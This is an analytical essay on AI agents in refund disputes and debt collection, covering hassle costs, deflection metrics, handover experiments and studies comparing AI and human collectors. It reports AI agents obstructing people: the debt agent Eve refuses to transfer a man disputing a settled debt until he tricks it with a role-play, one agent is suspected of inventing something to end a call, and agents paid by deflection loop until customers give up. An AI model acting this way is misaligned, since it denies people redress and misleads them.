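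The direction of the effect is also unclear. Tired judges supposedly refuse parole because refusing is easy, and tired doctors prescribe for the same reason. By that logic, a tired customer might accept a poor voucher, hang up, or keep repeating her demand because she can't face thinking about the alternatives. We can't predict from the theory which she will do, and the difference is worth up to $120 to the company.

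The review does little to settle the matter. Choudhury and Saravanan sorted findings into themes and did not estimate an overall effect. They judged quality with a checklist for qualitative research, which covers whether participants' voices are adequately represented but not whether cases came in random order. They list the American arraignment study under "erroneous decisions" with a sample of 39,157, the part of the data in which Shroff and Vamvourellis found no effect of time. They mention the study of Swedish nurses in their introduction but do not include it among the 23 studies they reviewed.

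### Effort now and effort later

Research on mental effort may fit a refund call better than research on fatigue. Johnson and Most (2022), in *Taking the path of least resistance now, but not later*, asked students to choose between $20 for typing a list of words backwards and a smaller sum for no work. They adjusted the smaller sum until each student had no preference. That sum is what the $20 was worth to the student after accounting for the work, and the drop from $20 is called effort discounting.

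The 72 students in the analysis valued an offer of $20 for typing 100 words at $7.63 on average if they had to do it immediately, $9.04 if both the work and the money came a day later, and $10.17 if both came a month later. For typing only 25 words, the delay made little difference ($15.39 now, $16.04 in a month).

The students had done only a short practice task, so they were unwilling rather than tired. The woman should add this kind of unwillingness to the $20 worth of time when she decides whether to call again. But 100 words also take longer to type than 25, so some of the discount reflects the value of the students' time.

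In the second experiment of *Temporal dynamics of effort discounting* (Yang and Holroyd, 2026), 45 people considered doing a memory task in which they would watch a stream of letters and respond when a letter matched the one a set number of places back. Looking further back is harder but takes no longer. All payments came a month later, regardless of when the work was due, so only the timing of the effort varied. People valued the reward for the hardest version about 9 percentage points lower if they had to do it now than if they could do it in a week. For the four easiest of the six levels, timing made no reliable difference.

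This suggests that someone can lose a refund without ever deciding to give it up. On Sunday the woman intends to call on Monday evening. On Monday evening the effort is immediate and seems worse than it did on Sunday, so she puts the call off until Tuesday. After enough delays, she misses the deadline or forgets. Applying the experiments to refunds is a guess, since they offered small sums for laboratory puzzles, but people who have put off an expense claim will find it plausible.

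Long stretches of hard work may also change what people choose. In *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) gave one group demanding mental tasks for about six hours and another group easier versions. The first group shifted towards rewards that came sooner and took less effort, such as a voucher tonight instead of a refund after two more calls. The study is more relevant to someone who calls after a hard day at work than to someone who spends forty minutes on the phone on a Saturday morning.

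In *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (2016), Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues repeatedly warned 88 participants that pressing the Escape key would destroy the study's data. Some participants later slept in the laboratory, while others stayed up all night. In the morning, the researchers asked everyone to sign a statement that falsely said they had pressed the key. After one request, 18% of the rested participants signed, compared with 50% of those who had stayed up.

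That is a large effect on behavior close to giving in to an official-sounding request. However, a night without sleep affects people far more than a long call does, and signing had no serious consequences. The result is a reason to worry about people who are already short of sleep when the phone rings, such as new parents and night workers.

### A customer on her third call

Nurses and judges are a poor guide to how fatigue affects a customer on her third call. They are trained, they are paid for their time, and they decide about other people's problems. The customer is arguing about her own money with a company that gains if she gives up, and she may have been angry since the first call.

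The customer can also hang up, whereas a nurse has to finish the call and take the next one. Andersson and colleagues explain that theories of mental fatigue mainly predict that tired people become less willing to make an effort, and quitting is the obvious way for a customer to save effort. A study of nurses could therefore easily miss the effect that matters most in a refund dispute. On the other hand, a nurse makes about 21 separate judgements in a typical shift, which ought to be more tiring than returning to the same decision all evening, and a customer who badly wants the $120 may push through her tiredness. The Swedish result makes a large, general effect of fatigue unlikely, but it leaves fairly open whether fatigue would affect the customer's decision.

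Attrition can work even when fatigue doesn't affect the customer's decisions. In the earlier example, the woman stops after two failed calls because she correctly judges that a third isn't worth $20 of her time. A company can outlast a customer who makes no errors of judgement if its own time costs it almost nothing.

Nobody seems to have measured how people's decisions change over a long exchange with an AI agent, though the experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give volunteers a real claim worth $40 and have an agent offer them $15 to settle after either five or fifty minutes, chosen at random. They would tell everyone, truthfully, that holding out for the full amount will take another twenty minutes. If more people accept at fifty minutes, the remaining time can't be the reason, because it is the same for both groups. Asking them again the next morning would show whether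 they regret it. The researchers would also have to count everyone who quit before the offer, because those who remain after fifty minutes will be the most stubborn, and looking only at them could hide the effect completely.

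## Delay and gatekeeping in customer service

A company can save money from a customer's time costs only if she has to spend time on the complaint process before the company pays her. Companies made customers do this long before AI, often by ensuring that the first employee they reached couldn't grant their request.

### A first level with little authority

*Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) models two-level customer service as a game between a company and a dissatisfied customer. The company limits how much its first-level employees may pay out. A customer who wants more has to take the claim to someone with more authority, such as a manager, which takes extra time and annoys her. The main result is that a company can make more profit with two levels than with one.

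An example with invented numbers shows where the profit comes from. Suppose first-level employees can pay up to $40, managers pay every valid claim in full, and escalating costs a customer $30 worth of hassle. Three customers call with valid claims:

- **$35 claim.** The customer gets the full amount on the first call.
- **$60 claim.** The employee offers $40. Escalating would bring only $20 more, so the customer takes the $40.
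- **$120 claim.** Escalating would bring $80 more, so the customer escalates and gets the full amount.

The company pays $195 instead of the $215 it owes. The $20 saving comes entirely from the $60 customer, who sensibly gives up a third of a valid claim. A limit of $31 would save more, because the $35 and $60 customers would both settle for $31 and the company would pay $182. But a limit of $0 would be too strict to save anything, because all three customers would have more than $30 to gain by going to a manager, and the company would pay the full $215.

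Two levels help the company much less if escalating is easy. With the $40 limit and only $5 of hassle, the $60 customer would escalate too, so the company would save nothing on refunds and use more of its managers' time. According to *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016), an early summary of the model, tiers are profitable only if customers' hassle costs are high enough. The summary also predicts that companies selling expensive products will give first-level employees more authority, presumably because customers with a lot at stake would escalate anyway.

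Hassle also screens out false claims. In an article for general readers, *Why is customer service so bad?*, Dukes and Zhu give the example of a shop that makes customers bring in a laptop to prove it is defective. A customer who is lying gets nothing from the trip, but an honest one has to spend an afternoon on it to get a refund.

Customers with higher hassle costs lose more. If two customers each have a valid $120 claim, and escalating it would cost one of them $30 and the other $90, the first gets $120 and the second settles for $40. Dukes and Zhu suggest that women, African Americans and Latinos may have higher hassle costs and would then get smaller refunds on average. They deduced this from the model and from other research, such as Federal Trade Commission work on who complains, not from refund records.

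Competition can make delay and gatekeeping unprofitable, because an annoyed customer may leave. Zhu told the University of Minnesota that companies relying on long-term customers use fewer tiers and offer more redress, though they probably charge more to cover it. *A Model for Customer Complaint Management*, an earlier paper in the same journal, treats compensation as a way to keep customers and works out how much market share it can win. The two theories are compatible if the first applies to companies with few rivals, such as a cable company, and the second to companies with many, such as a shop.

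A handful of competitors may not be enough, however. Dukes told Financial History (2024) that when one of a few large companies moves its phone service to chatbots to save on labour, the others have an incentive to follow. A customer who switches companies would then reach another chatbot.

All this is theory, though Dukes and Zhu did interview call centre managers. One Indian call centre they describe barred first-level staff from giving any refunds, and callers who insisted had to phone the US headquarters during business hours. Zhu told the Star Tribune (*'Your call is important to us'*, 2020) that they had not independently measured how companies in different industries handle complaints. The interviews show that such arrangements exist, but not how many people drop valid claims or how much companies save.

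### When the first level is software

An AI agent with a refund limit fits the model and changes the company's costs. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026) note in *Customer Service Operations* that a chatbot has a fixed development cost and can then handle a virtually unlimited number of customers. Five more minutes of questions cost the company about 20 cents.

The handover also tends to be worse. Dada and colleagues distinguish a warm transfer, in which the first agent explains the problem to the next one, from a cold transfer, in which the customer has to start again. Chatbots typically make cold transfers. In the researchers' survey, customers preferred warm transfers even when they had to wait longer.

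In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) asked 400 people about a recent customer service episode. Between 77% and 79% of chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with 24% to 33% of those who dealt with a person. But chatbots had solved only 34% to 42% of the problems, while human agents had solved 79% to 87%, so customers often still have to wait for a person after trying the chatbot.

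The researchers then tested how people respond to that prospect. Participants made 33 choices between waiting in line for guaranteed help and getting immediate attention that might fail, in which case they had to queue for a second agent. In a typical choice, both routes took 40 seconds on average. Participants later had to sit through three of their choices in real time, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

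Someone who cared only about saving time would pick the two-stage route in about 5.5 of every 11 choices. In a version with no mention of chatbots and no uncertainty about the wait, people picked it about 4.4 times, because they would rather wait longer than go through a transfer. They picked it less often when it might fail. Labelling the first stage a chatbot made a clear difference only when the waits were twice as long. When a human agent and a chatbot had identical waits and success rates, people chose each about equally often.

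So participants mostly disliked the process, and a chatbot that often fails frustrates customers beyond the time it takes. We can't estimate the size of this added frustration from the experiment, because the longest wait in line was 80 seconds and nobody had a refund at stake. Participants could also choose a human agent, while a customer who has to go through the AI agent can only put up with it or quit.

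When waits were short, people chose the chatbot more often if it told them when it couldn't help than if it always suggested a solution, right or wrong. When waits were longer, doing so had no detectable effect, but showing the average total time for each route raised chatbot use by up to 20 percentage points. Kagan and colleagues estimate that changes like these, together with a shorter queue for people the chatbot couldn't help, could cut staffing costs by up to 19.7% at moderately busy companies. Even a company that only wants to save on wages therefore has good reason to be open about what its AI agent can't do.

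### A field experiment at Alibaba

The best field data on handovers from AI to people come from Taobao, the Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 text chats from August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of 647 service workers to supervise an AI agent that answered standard questions. These workers handled all other chats themselves, and the remaining 345 worked without the agent.

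The AI agent handled 11,069 chats, and about 65% of them ended up with a person. In 44% of chats, a monitoring program found that the request was beyond the agent's abilities. In 9%, the program detected frustration or doubt, and in 12% the supervisor stepped in first. The agent ran on 2024 technology, so newer models might need less help.

For the standard questions, chats became 16.8% shorter and ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days did not measurably change. The researchers also matched each AI chat to a similar one that a person had handled throughout:

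| How the AI chat ended | Length | Returned within seven days | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on because the request was too hard | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Passed on because the customer was upset | 41% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| Supervisor stepped in | 10% longer | 3 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| AI agent finished alone | 65% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

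Workers also replied more slowly to customers who reached them after getting upset, sent them fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw these chats as lost causes because the program tended to pass them on late. Zhu had complained to the Star Tribune years earlier that companies using AI to detect emotion "will only transfer you when you are about to explode." Such a rule also penalises customers who stay polite.

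The figures for upset customers probably overstate the harm from the AI agent, because everyone in the AI group became upset, while many in the comparison group presumably stayed calm. Matching can account for the type of question and the customer's history, but not for anger that develops during the chat.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Customers served only by the AI agent gave much lower ratings but came back no more often. Wang and colleagues infer that these customers disliked the agent's style but that it solved their problems about as well as a person would. That may be right, but customers who give up don't come back either, so the return rate doesn't show whether their problems were solved. The researchers did not measure how many people with valid claims gave up.

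An older study has the same gap. Dukes and Zhu cite 2010 research by Mike Desmarais in which a third of complaining customers had to call at least twice, and they point out that it leaves out everyone who gave up after one call.

### Deflection as a target

Many companies judge an AI agent by its deflection or containment rate, the share of contacts that end without a human employee handling them. This rate is easy to measure and closely related to labor costs, but it also counts customers who give up and hang up as successes.

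By this measure, the chats that Alibaba's agent finished alone would look excellent, since they were short, involved no employee and didn't increase repeat contacts. Only the ratings would show a problem, and customers rated just 17% of the chats in the study.

How a company pays an outside supplier can make this worse. Suppose a supplier of AI agents earns $1 for every contact that ends without a transfer to an employee. The supplier earns $1 if its agent refunds the woman's $120 on her first call, and nothing if the agent transfers her. If the agent talks in circles until she hangs up, and she calls twice more with the same result before giving up, the supplier earns $3.

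The company could refuse to pay for a call if the customer calls again within a week. That would cancel the fees for her first two calls, but the supplier would still earn $1 for the third, after which she gave up, exhausted. It would have earned the same amount by helping her. To stop rewarding unresolved calls, the company would have to pay only when the refund arrives or the customer confirms that the problem is solved. But she may confirm too early. In tests by Meyer and colleagues, simulated customers often believed that failed calls had succeeded.

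Not all suppliers charge this way. Executives and engineers interviewed by Dada and colleagues in 2022 said that clients of BlackBeltHelp, which runs help desks for universities and colleges, paid for engineers to train the chatbot, not for each request it resolved. The supplier therefore earns nothing extra for ending a call, but it still has some incentive to do so if clients renew their contracts because fewer calls reach their staff.

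Companies can create the same problem without a supplier. Small (2026) argues in *People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots* that companies measuring success by deflection end up trapping people in loops. The article gives no data on how common this is, but the metric gives companies a clear incentive to let it happen.

Alibaba's pay scheme had a milder version of this. Workers were paid by the number of chats for standard questions, and Wang and colleagues mention a quality bonus only for the other questions. This gave workers little reason to spend ten minutes winning back an angry customer. It can't explain why upset customers got less effort than customers with hard questions, because the pay was the same for both.

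### What customers report

Nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, according to Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025). That failure rate was almost four times the rate for AI use in general. Qualtrics, which sells software for measuring customer experience, surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries in the third quarter of 2025 for its 2026 trends report. Half of consumers worried that AI would keep them from reaching a human.

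The same figure means about four in five users did see some benefit. "No benefit" could be anything from a wrong answer about opening hours to a lost refund, so the survey provides little evidence about attrition.

A second survey, for Qualtrics' *The future of customer service* (2026), asked 7,001 consumers in seven countries about their most recent service interaction. It ran in December 2025 and January 2026. AI agents scored 4.41 for friendliness, tied with social media for the highest score of any channel, and 4.08 for understanding the problem. The score for understanding was only 0.08 points below the average of 4.16 across all channels, though Qualtrics emphasises how low it was. Ratings for understanding depended far more on whether the agent solved the problem, falling from 4.44 when it did to 2.78 when it didn't.

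General opinion is much more hostile. Willing's *Qualtrics Finds Cynicism Around AI Threatens Customer Loyalty* reports that 95% of UK consumers in the trends survey would prefer not to deal with chatbots at all. About 80% said they had not recently used AI-based customer service, so much of the dislike must come from older experiences or from reputation.

### The companies' case

Speed is the companies' best argument for using AI agents. The Taobao chats that the AI agent finished alone took about a third as long as similar chats with a person, although customers rated them lower. In *AI in customer service from hype to measurable value* (2026), over half of the more than 550 senior decision-makers surveyed by the consultancy Roland Berger reported a significant impact from AI, including better response times. They were judging their own projects, but the Taobao experiment also supports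 the claim that AI is faster.

AI can also improve the service that human workers give. In Dada and colleagues' model, a company that adds a chatbot may keep its staff and let them spend longer on each customer. Something similar happened at Taobao, where workers who supervised the AI agent got ratings 0.09 points higher on the chats they handled themselves, apparently because they switched away from those chats less often. The gain was small but applied to 94% of all chats in the study. Across all chats, service became 3.2% faster with no significant change in ratings.

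AI can help without acting as a gatekeeper. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a field experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 human agents and more than 250,000 conversations. Agents who received AI-suggested replies answered 22% faster, and their messages scored higher for empathy. But customers with repeated complaints felt hardly any better, because polite messages don't fix recurring delivery problems.

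Consistency is another advantage of AI agents. A human employee may give in to whoever complains most forcefully, whereas an AI agent can apply one rule to everyone. If the agent can pay the full $120 to anyone with a valid claim, nobody has to escalate, and the customers who find escalating most burdensome gain the most. If it can pay only $40, the same consistency means that everyone has to escalate to get the full amount.

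Companies argue that cutting spending on call centre wages and false claims makes products cheaper, because customers ultimately pay for both. That is plausible where competition is strong, and Zhu's comment that more generous companies probably charge more supports it. But Dukes's early summary predicts higher prices and profits where customers have larger hassle costs. Companies may pass on savings on wages, but the model gives much less reason to expect them to pass on money saved by wearing customers down.

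### Obstruction, indifference and malfunction

A customer stuck with an AI agent usually can't tell why. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, dealt with several AI agents from Xfinity, a US internet provider, over a faulty connection. The contributor suspected that one agent had made something up to end the call, and wondered whether Xfinity had programmed such outcomes. A later agent offered a technician's visit, and the technician found a weak signal and a defective device. To return the device, the contributor had to go back to the chatbot. Poor design seems more likely than deliberate obstruction, because a company determined to avoid costs would be unlikely to send a technician, but this account isn't enough to rule out either explanation.

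Customers may get stuck because of deliberate obstruction, indifference or malfunction. Comerica's alleged policy of dropping calls on purpose would be obstruction. A company is indifferent if it adopts an AI agent to save on wages, hears that customers are getting stuck, and does nothing because none of its targets depend on fixing the problem. The delivery company DPD had a malfunction in 2024, when its chatbot failed to find a customer's parcel and then, at his request, wrote a poem about how useless it was. TweakTown reported that DPD blamed a system update and switched the chatbot off immediately.

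The direction of the errors is a useful clue. A broken agent should sometimes pay people who are owed nothing, while an obstructive one makes nearly all its mistakes in the company's favour. Indifference can produce the same one-sided pattern over time, because managers quickly notice errors that cost money and seldom hear about the rest. Other evidence can help to separate them:

| Evidence | Obstruction | Indifference | Malfunction |
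|---|---|---|---|
| After complaints about a fault | The company keeps the fault because it saves money | The fault waits for months | The company repairs it or switches the agent off |
| Sales line compared with refund line | Sales works well, refunds don't | Whichever line managers watch works better | Either may fail |
| Internal records | Staff chose a version because it lowered payouts | Reports track deflection but not solved problems | Records show fault reports and repairs |

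Internal records are the strongest of these, particularly the company's own tests. Suppose a company adds one more question to its refund calls for a random half of customers and finds that fewer valid claims get paid. It may have added the question in good faith to catch fraud, but if fraud has not fallen and it keeps the question after seeing that result, it can no longer call the lost refunds an accident. Customers almost never see such tests, so complaints and surveys alone will rarely show which explanation is right.

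## Persistent calling in debt collection

Most debt collection calls go unanswered, so collectors call again, and they increasingly leave the calling to AI agents.

WIRED described one such call in May 2026, in a report that Futurism summarised. Eve, a voice agent for the collection company ProCollect, contacted a man named Ben about a $266 dispute with a former landlord that he had already settled. Eve asked whether he would like to pay by card or bank transfer, and refused to connect him to a person. Ben had expected questions about repayment terms to get him transferred. He eventually drew the agent into a role-play in which he was "just a little guy" and his debt was a giantess. After a few minutes of this, he reached an employee, who confirmed that the debt was settled.

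At current prices, the call probably cost ProCollect well under a dollar. A less inventive person might have given up on reaching anyone and waited for the next call, or paid the $266 a second time.

### How AI collectors work now

Human collectors have to choose whom to call. Zowie, a company that sells AI agents, says smaller debts often go uncollected because staff never get round to them, whereas an AI agent can call everyone on the list, including in the evening. Futurism reports that Altur, a startup that runs AI call centres, places more than 2.5 million debt calls a month.

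Nutun, a South African company, uses an AI agent called Zoey to collect debts it has bought. According to company figures reported in Cline (2026), *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month*, Zoey made more than 1.8 million calls in one month and collected almost R7 million, or a little under R4 (somewhat over 20 US cents) per call. Nutun puts the number of accounts at more than 80,000. If all the calls went to 80,000 people, each received an average of about 22 that month, but the average could be lower if Zoey called many more accounts.

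In a 30-minute demonstration, Zoey attempted almost 6,000 calls and logged about 15 hours of conversation, an average of nine seconds per attempt. Most people must have ignored the phone or hung up almost at once. The calls still interrupted them, but the 15-hour total doesn't measure those interruptions.

*Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a Thai agent that, when someone answers, must confirm it has reached the debtor before it mentions the debt. It then names the creditor and the amount. The agent picks everything it says from a list of approved sentences, 57 in a typical setup, so it can't invent a threat. It could still repeat an approved sentence too often, so a creditor can also cap the number of times the agent asks for payment.

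Such rules are only partly enforceable. In the typical setup, software could automatically check 8 of the 35 rules, and the other 27 were plain instructions to the model. Training made the agent much better at following the procedure, raising the number of test scenarios it passed from 15 to 40 out of 43.

The creditor also decides what the agent may offer. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation based on common terms, in which the collector could waive up to 30% of the debt, ask for 5% to 50% of it within two weeks, and spread the rest over 3 to 24 months. Zowie keeps limits like these in ordinary code outside the language model, so the agent can't exceed them however long someone pleads. A debtor facing such an agent is in the same position as a customer calling a refund line that has no tool for issuing refunds.

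Companies can also adjust an AI agent's tone. Nutun's chief executive, Robert Amoils, said the company had changed Zoey's "harshness" about five months earlier, but did not say whether Zoey had become harsher or gentler. In parts of the portfolio, the change brought "a bigger pipeline, slightly lower conversion, but a better net outcome", which presumably means that more people agreed to pay but a smaller share of those who agreed actually paid. The change worked less well elsewhere.

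AI debt collectors differ in when they transfer calls to a person. Zoey passes complicated arrangements to an employee with a summary, so the debtor doesn't have to start again. Eve kept talking to a man who said he owed nothing instead of transferring him, though a dispute about whether the debt exists should be one of the clearest reasons to do so.

### A lender that compared AI callers with people

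Totals like Nutun's include money from people who would have paid anyway, so measuring the effect of the calls requires comparing similar debtors who got different callers. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using records of more than 22 million late-payment cases from 2021 and 2022 at a large Chinese online lender.

The lender introduced AI callers in 2018. In a typical call, the AI asked the borrower to pay within two hours, or by the end of the day if the borrower wanted longer. It warned of late fees, a damaged credit record and more phone calls. It sorted the borrower's replies into seven categories and answered from scripts in a recognisably synthetic voice. If a borrower said they had already paid, it told them its records still showed a balance and suggested checking the app.

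Two of the lender's rules made it possible to compare AI and human callers fairly. Under one, borrowers with no more than 300 yuan (about $42) of principal left stayed with AI callers almost permanently, while the lender passed larger debts to human callers by the sixth day after the due date. Someone who owes 295 yuan is much like someone who owes 305, so a jump in repayment at 300 yuan is probably due to the caller. Choi and colleagues estimated that jump from about a million cases between 100 and 500 yuan. They also checked that age, credit score and the amount overdue did not jump at the same point.

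The other comparison was a true experiment on larger debts. Each month the lender took a random 10% of borrowers who were late for the second time and split them in half. AI callers handled one half from day 2 to day 5, and then people took over. People handled the other half throughout. The experiment covered 147,424 cases.

The table shows the average share of the overdue amount that the lender had collected by each day. Later payments count for slightly less because Choi and colleagues discounted them at 24% a year.

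| Days after due date | Small debts, AI callers | Small debts, people by day 6 | Larger debts, AI to day 5, then people | Larger debts, people throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.8% | 20.6% | 18.0% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 41.8% | 46.8% | 38.9% | 51.0% |
| 10 | 58.1% | 65.8% | 61.2% | 63.5% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 82.4% | 73.4% | 74.1% |
| 360 | 82.8% | 87.5% | 80.2% | 80.9% |

On small debts, AI callers were 9 percentage points behind after a month and still about 5 points behind after a year. Some debts just above the cutoff also started with an AI caller, so the early gap would probably have been wider in a comparison with human callers alone.

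In the experiment, the AI callers fell 12 points behind in four days of calling. People closed most of that gap within days of taking over. At day 30, 0.8 points remained after adjustment for the calendar month, and this had hardly changed a year later.

Borrowers who had started with an AI caller were also slightly more likely to pay late again, an effect caused by four days of phone calls. Of these borrowers, 62.7% missed the next monthly payment, compared with 60.4% of those who had only dealt with people. The difference was still 1.3 percentage points for the twelfth payment.

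Choi and colleagues tested whether any weak start does similar damage. They looked at borrowers whose first call from a person came at a weekend, when calls work less well, and at borrowers whose first caller was inexperienced. Both groups paid slightly less at the start and caught up within days or weeks. This suggests that the damage is particular to AI, but it isn't conclusive, because the weekend callers were only 1.5 points behind on the first day and the AI callers were nearly 9 points behind. We don't know how a much worse human caller would have affected the relationship.

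### Why borrowers paid people more

Choi and colleagues think promises are a large part of the explanation. In the first call they answered, 44% of borrowers called by an AI promised to pay, compared with 65% of those called by a person. Borrowers who promised an AI were also less likely to pay the same day (34%, compared with 54% of those who promised a person).

Among borrowers who made no promise, payment rates were much closer, at 22% for AI callers and 28% for human callers. Making a promise was therefore associated with a much larger rise in payment when the caller was human. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep a promise to an AI and less uncomfortable about breaking it. The figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because borrowers choose whether to promise, and those who promise a person may differ from those who promise an AI.

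AI callers counted only promises to pay that day, while human callers counted promises to pay by the end of the next day. This could explain why human callers recorded more promises, but not why borrowers were more likely to pay on the same day after promising a human caller.

Pay may also explain some of the difference between the human and machine callers. The lender's human callers earned more when they collected more, and a caller who obtained a promise could keep the case for another day. They therefore had a personal reason to push for a promise and then chase it, which a scripted machine does not have.

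Human callers also phoned more often than AI, which fits poorly with the idea that AI wins by persistence. On the first day of calling in the experiment, human callers averaged 6.12 calls per borrower and AI averaged 4.75. On small debts, human callers phoned two to four times as often as AI during the first 25 days. The lender chose not to have its software call far more often, although it could have.

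The lender assigned borrowers to human callers at random, so Choi and colleagues could test whether the extra calls explained the difference by comparing callers who habitually phoned more or less than their peers. The number of calls per borrower made no consistent difference to repayment. Shorter gaps between calls helped a little, and the AI's longer gaps could account for 1.7 of the 8.8 points it lost on the first day. Slower follow-up after a promise might account for another 1.4. More than half of the 8.8 points remains unexplained.

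First conversations with AI callers lasted 28 seconds on average, compared with 47 seconds for human callers, although borrowers were no more likely to hang up on an AI within ten seconds. Human callers seem to have been better at keeping borrowers talking and dealing with whatever came up. Consistent with this, *Personal Communication in an Automated World* (2025) found that late borrowers who spoke to a bank employee were more likely to pay and less likely to fall behind again, and that the likeability of the employee's voice made a difference.

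Human callers at the Chinese lender were also quicker than the AI to pressure borrowers by ringing their "emergency contacts", usually parents or colleagues. In April 2022 the lender stopped all such calls before day 5, and the AI's deficit by day 4 shrank from 13.3 points to 9.4. The tactic probably helped human callers collect, but it wasn't the main reason they did better.

### How much has changed since 2022

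The AI in this study predates the language models that companies use now. It could not follow a complicated explanation, and it ended calls when a reply didn't fit its categories. A modern voice agent can discuss a job loss or a billing error at length, and many people may not notice that it is software.

Better conversation should narrow the gap, but it is hard to know by how much. The lender upgraded its AI five times during the study. The clearest improvement raised collections by 3 points over the first five days, but the human callers who took over on day 6 then collected less, presumably because the easier borrowers had already paid. The upgrade did not detectably reduce the lasting damage. If the problem is that borrowers feel no duty to a machine, a more fluent machine won't fix it unless they mistake it for a person. Choi and colleagues worry that if people can no longer tell AI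 callers from human ones, they may assume every caller is an AI and cooperate less with the humans too.

Nobody seems to have published a randomized trial of a debt collector built on a current language model. The newer figures come from vendors. In a statement published by Y Combinator, Altur says it collected more than $6 million in Mexico in its first six months using only AI agents. AI Rudder advertises a 5% to 10% rise in repayment rates at major financial institutions. AI Rudder's claim could be true without contradicting the Chinese results, because the effect depends heavily on what the AI calls replaced, and an AI that does worse than a trained caller can easily do better than no call.

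### Fewer calls to better-chosen people

AI can also help collectors without talking to borrowers. Yijun Zhou and Qingchen Wang ran a randomized field experiment in the Netherlands in which an algorithm decided which late borrowers to phone. According to the abstract reproduced by Boltz (2024) in *Law Review (Economics)*, repayment was higher, with fewer calls, than when collection officers decided. The algorithm found useful signals in the notes collectors typed after earlier conversations, including hints about why someone wasn't paying.

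The Dutch result is evidence against the theory that calling more is enough to recover debts. It fits the Chinese finding that human callers who phoned more often did not reliably collect more. Extra calls may add little because some people have only forgotten a bill and may need one reminder, while others have lost a job and may be unable to pay however often they are called.

Choosing carefully whom to call saves money mainly when calls are expensive. An algorithm that removes a third of the calls is worth having when employees' time is scarce. But if each call costs 3 cents, the collector saves very little by leaving people alone and may prefer to call everyone just in case.

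### Less shame, and perhaps less payment

Debtors may mind AI callers less than the ProCollect story suggests. For *AI in Debt Collection*, Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026) asked 3,514 people in eleven European countries to read a scripted phone call about an unpaid bill. Half read a version with a human assistant and half read one with an AI. Both versions ended with an agreement to pay in instalments.

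The clearest difference was in stigma, measured by statements such as "I felt judged by my conversation partner". On a scale from 1 to 5, readers of the human call averaged 2.40 and readers of the AI call 2.09, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. The human call scored slightly higher for fairness (4.33 against 4.24) and empathy (4.08 against 3.97), and its readers were slightly more willing to return a favour, for instance by writing a review. The AI call scored slightly higher for efficiency. Trust in the information averaged 4.23 for both calls.

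Two of the three researchers work for PAIR Finance, a debt collection company, and the study's design favored AI. Participants needed no experience of debt. The human version of the script described a longer wait and more pauses, which would have affected the efficiency ratings. Most importantly, participants read about an AI that solved the problem in one call, which is very different from getting a twentieth call about a debt you have already paid.

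Still, the stigma result is believable, and it may help explain the Chinese study. People find it easier to talk about debt with something that can't look down on them, and they could feel less bound by promises to it for the same reason. A humane collector might accept lower repayment to give debtors that relief, but one that only wanted the money would have a motive to make its AI sound more human or more severe.

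### AI collectors that give in too easily

Researchers can test newer models cheaply by having another model play the debtor. In *Everyone is unique*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a test called DebtBench this way. They started with 1,000 real conversations between collectors and debtors and used language models to generate 11,000 fictional debtors, each with a financial history, a personality and some knowledge of the law. A debtor might be evasive or dare the collector to sue. They kept 1,000 of these debtors for testing and had the model Qwen3-32B play them against 16 AI collectors.

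Most of the collectors reached an agreement less than 75% of the time. GPT-4o reached one 89% of the time, in about six turns on average, while DeepSeek-R1 did so 52% of the time. Models built for step-by-step reasoning tended to do worse than general ones.

The collectors also conceded more than a creditor would want, offering large discounts or accepting very small first payments to get a deal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had found the same in their earlier simulation with 390 test cases. Most models recovered between 87% and 95% of the debt, while two finance professionals doing the same task recovered 98.5%. The models took 21 to 51 days to bring in the first quarter of the money, compared with 17 for the professionals. Two people are a very small baseline, but the findings of the two studies agree.

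A language model left to negotiate by itself tends to be agreeable, so a debtor who keeps pleading may get a better deal. This is almost the reverse of the stubborn agent in the bargaining models. Companies can easily correct it by putting the limits in fixed code, as Zowie does, or by training the model to hold firm. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, DebtGPT, for both the creditor's return and the debtor's experience of the conversation, and it performed about as well as GPT-4o. Another developer could train a model for the creditor's return alone.

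Simulations can't show whether persistence works. A simulated debtor has no other demands on its time or money, and it loses nothing by promising to pay. It also can't let the phone ring or block the number, which is what most real debtors do first. Each test is a single conversation, whereas the pressure of real collection comes from repeated calls. Twenty people with experience in finance rated the DebtBench conversations as fairly realistic, at about 4 out of 5, but realistic dialogue doesn't mean that the speaker would pay. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to how firmly the newest models would negotiate.

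### Cheap enough to work badly

A collector might keep calling even if the calls hardly work, because each call costs so little. Nutun estimated that Zoey would attempt about 90,000 calls on the day of its demonstration and collect around R330,000, or roughly $20,000. Autocalls, which sells AI collection agents, advertises a cost of 3 cents per attempt. At that price, the day's calls would cost about $2,700, so they would cover their cost even if 86% of the money would have been paid without them.

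Autocalls puts the cost of a human collector's call at more than $5, which seems far too high for an unanswered call. But even at 50 cents an attempt, 90,000 calls would cost $45,000, more than twice what they brought in. Much of this calling therefore probably would not happen if people had to do it.

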